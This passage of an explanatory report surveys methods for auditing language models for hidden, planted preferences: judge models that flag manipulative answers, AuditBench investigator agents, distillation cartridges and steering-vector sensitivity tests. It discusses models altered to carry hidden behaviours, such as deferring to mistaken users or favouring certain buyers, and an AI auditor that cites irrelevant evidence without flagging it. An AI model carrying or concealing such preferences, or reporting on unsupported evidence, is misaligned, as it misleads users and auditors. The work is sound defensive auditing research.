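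The table shows the results for four judges, first when they knew which kind of manipulation to look for and then when they didn't.

| Judge | False alarms, kind known | Missed, kind known | False alarms, kind unknown | Missed, kind unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 12% | 19% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 18% | 10% | 27% |
| o3 | 10% | 22% | 3% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 7% | 66% | 2% |

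When judges weren't told which kind of manipulation to look for, o3 missed half of the manipulative answers and Claude Opus 4 flagged two thirds of the clean ones. GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than the older GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulation, so a newer judge isn't necessarily better. Even with all ten definitions, o3 still missed a third of the manipulative answers.

Srivastav and colleagues found that the judges' flags become unreliable when manipulation is rare, for the same reason that most users' suspicions would be wrong. At GPT-4.1's error rates, if 1% of answers were manipulative, only about 8% of its flags would be correct when the kind of manipulation was known, and about 4% when it wasn't. They argue that bans on manipulative AI will be hard to enforce until detection improves.

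These results apply to individual answers. To test a whole model, the auditor can compare how often the judge flags its answers with how often it flags a reference model's. If a fifth of the suspect model's answers were manipulative, GPT-4.1 would flag about 31% of all that model's answers, compared with 19% of a clean model's. An auditor could detect that difference with about 200 answers from each model. If only 1% were manipulative, the flag rates would differ by 0.6 percentage points, and the auditor would need more than 60,000 answers from each. Counting suppliers' names avoids the judge's errors, but it can only detect preferences the auditor has thought to look for.

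### Automated investigators

An investigator agent can choose its own questions and follow up on suspicious answers. In the AuditBench experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. It could always send ordinary messages and system prompts, and in most tests it had one extra tool. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

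| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Varied passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Varied prompts that make the model write a user's message | 53.2% |
| Varied opening words that the model must use in its reply | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tool that tests models in long conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering, which changes the model's internal state to encourage honest answers | 22.3% |

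For the three most successful tools, a helper model wrote the varied inputs. When the investigator had to write them itself, success fell to about 35%, no better than with ordinary chat, partly because it often ignored the tools. In two thirds of the runs where it could have asked the model being investigated to continue plain text, it never did.

Different tools found different behaviours. With Petri's summaries, the investigator detected models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it detected models with strong concerns about animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Ordinary chat rarely revealed the models that favoured Anthropic researchers. When the investigator had those models write user messages, they wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two versions. This method could help find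 conditional preferences, since the model may reveal the kind of buyer that triggers them.

Success also depended on how a model had acquired its behaviour. Average success across the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. No extra tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest group, so a failed investigation is weak evidence that a model has no hidden preference.

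Even after a successful run, a real auditor wouldn't know which of the investigator's ten guesses was right. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure false alarms. An auditor should run the same investigator on unaltered models and test each of its guesses with new questions. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than those that develop more gradually in training.

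Honesty steering did badly partly because models admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator then followed these false leads. A later method may work better. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that honesty steering doubled the discovery rate on AuditBench. The paper's main methods change the model's internal state only at words where it appears dishonest, while the original tool changed it at every word. The doubled rate depends on the starting rate, so this result doesn't show that honesty steering now beats the 58.0% in the table.

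### Making a hidden preference easier to find

The method in *Distill to Detect* is meant to strengthen a preference before an investigator looks for it. It requires the suspect model's word probabilities and a copy of its base model.

1. The auditor freezes the base model and attaches a cartridge, a small block of adjustable numbers that works somewhat like hidden text before every prompt.
2. Software adjusts the cartridge until the base model's word probabilities resemble the suspect's on 5,000 ordinary instructions.
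3. An automated investigator questions the base model with the cartridge attached.

In step 2, the software tries to minimise the average of

D = Σ P(word | suspect) × log[P(word | suspect) ÷ P(word | base with cartridge)]

where the sum covers all possible next words. D is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The cartridge has about 4 million numbers and the model about 3 billion, so it can't reproduce every difference between the suspect and the base. It learns mainly the strongest consistent difference. If that is a preference for Fanta, the adapted model starts to mention Fanta where the suspect would not.

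The table shows how often Petri identified the planted preference.

| Model and preference | Suspect model | Base model with cartridge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, owls | 37% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Fanta | 33% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B, owls | 12% | 40% |
| Qwen3 4B, Fanta | 8% | 47% |

Training a full copy of the Llama model to imitate the suspect model raised detection of the Fanta preference only to 47%. Talaei and colleagues suggest that a full copy also learns when not to mention Fanta. After they trained one owl model further on mathematics, Petri still identified its preference in 28 of 30 sessions using their method.

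These models may have suited the method unusually well. The researchers planted each preference by training a model to imitate another that had a biased prompt, and the cartridge acts on the model much as a prompt does. They acknowledge that the method may work less well on preferences from poisoned data or triggers, so it might not find a behaviour like the one Souly and colleagues planted. They also instructed Petri to look for preferences, though they did not specify which one.

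They recommend trying cartridges of five sizes and reporting the highest detection rate. Choosing the highest of five rates makes a suspicious result more likely to occur by chance. The auditor should therefore run the same procedure, including the choice of the best size, on a fine-tuned model without a known preference and compare the two highest rates.

### Changing a concept inside the model

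Changing the words in a prompt may not isolate the concept an auditor wants to test. A loan application can suggest a person's gender through their job or history even if it never states it. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, change the concept inside the model instead. As a model reads a text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Comparing the activations for texts with masculine and feminine associations gives a direction that roughly represents gender. The auditor removes explicit gender from a test case and then moves the activations along this direction:

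h′ = (h − ρv̂) + λv

Here h is the activations for the case, v is the direction for gender, v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and ρ is how far h lies along v̂. Subtracting ρv̂ makes the case approximately neutral. The auditor then varies λ from −1 (masculine) to +1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2 and fits a straight line to the model's decisions. The slope of this line is the sensitivity score. A slope near zero means gender has little effect on the decision.

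The same test could compare suppliers instead of genders, though the study didn't try this. Suppose an auditor asks a model to rate an unnamed pump while moving its activations between supplier B (λ = −1) and supplier A (λ = 1). The model's probability of recommending the purchase is 40% at B, 50% at neutral (λ = 0) and 62% at A. The slope is (62 − 40) ÷ 2 = 11 percentage points per unit of λ. The auditor should decide before the test how large a slope is acceptable.

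Cyberey and colleagues compared their internal test with ordinary input tests in simulated court, credit, university admissions and medical decisions. In the credit task, changing an applicant's stated gender altered Llama 3.1's predictions of bad credit by less than 1 percentage point, but the internal test gave a score of 5 points, with men more likely to get a bad rating. In the court task, the legal model Saul-7B's conviction rates for speakers of African American and mainstream dialects differed by about 2.5 points, while the internal test gave a score of 20 points towards convicting Black defendants. In the admissions and medical tasks, both methods mostly found little bias.

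Scores of 2.5 and 20 aren't quite on the same scale, because an input test measures a difference between two versions of a text and the internal test measures a slope. The internal score can also change with the dataset. Saul-7B's conviction score fell from 19.7 to 4.6 when the researchers derived the race direction from another dataset, though the direction of bias stayed the same.

An input test that stated the defendant's race found a large bias in the opposite direction from the internal test, with a conviction rate 14.7 points lower for Black defendants. Cyberey and colleagues treat such reversals as evidence that input tests are unreliable, but this one also means that the internal score doesn't predict what Saul-7B does when a prompt states someone's race. Their best evidence that the internal test reflects real behaviour is that adding strong indirect cues about gender to the text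 moved the input results towards the internal ones.

This method requires access to the model's weights, and the auditor has to choose the concept in advance. A high score for supplier A would show that the model's decisions depend on something associated with A, but not that anyone had trained it to favour A.

### Convincing reports from irrelevant evidence

Internal evidence can also make an audit report look better supported than it is. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested this by giving an AI auditor, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, 60 passages from AI policy documents. The auditor wrote a report on each passage under ten conditions, which varied the extra evidence it received. Some of it described the internal activity of another model, Gemma 2 2B, as it read the passage. In one condition, Yoo secretly swapped in internal evidence from a different passage.

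Reports with the correct internal evidence cited an average of 10.1 items, and those with the swapped evidence cited 9.7. Reviewers scored reports from 1 to 5 for correctness and for misuse of evidence. With the swapped evidence, 39 of the 60 reports scored at least 4 on both, meaning they were largely right about the policy but relied on irrelevant evidence. Only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak.

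The auditor reached correct conclusions from the wrong internal evidence because it could still read the policy passage. An audit for hidden preferences may have no such passage, so irrelevant evidence could do more damage there. However, the experiment used a small model and didn't involve human auditors or searches for bias, so its error rates may not apply to the hospital's audit.

Even the correct internal evidence didn't improve the reports on its own. Reports based on it were, on average, about as correct as those based on extracts and notes from the passage (4.60 against 4.68), but they scored lower for supporting claims with the text (3.25 against 4.52). Combining both kinds of evidence raised usefulness from 4.68 to 4.92, but also raised misuse from 1.00 to 2.13.

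The hospital can use the same swap as a check. The person or model writing the report should also receive internal evidence from an unrelated model, without knowing which set is real. If both sets lead to the same finding about supplier A, the internal evidence didn't support it. If only the real set does, the auditor should turn the finding into a prediction, for example that the model favours A when the buyer is a public hospital, and test it by counting the model's recommendations on new questions.
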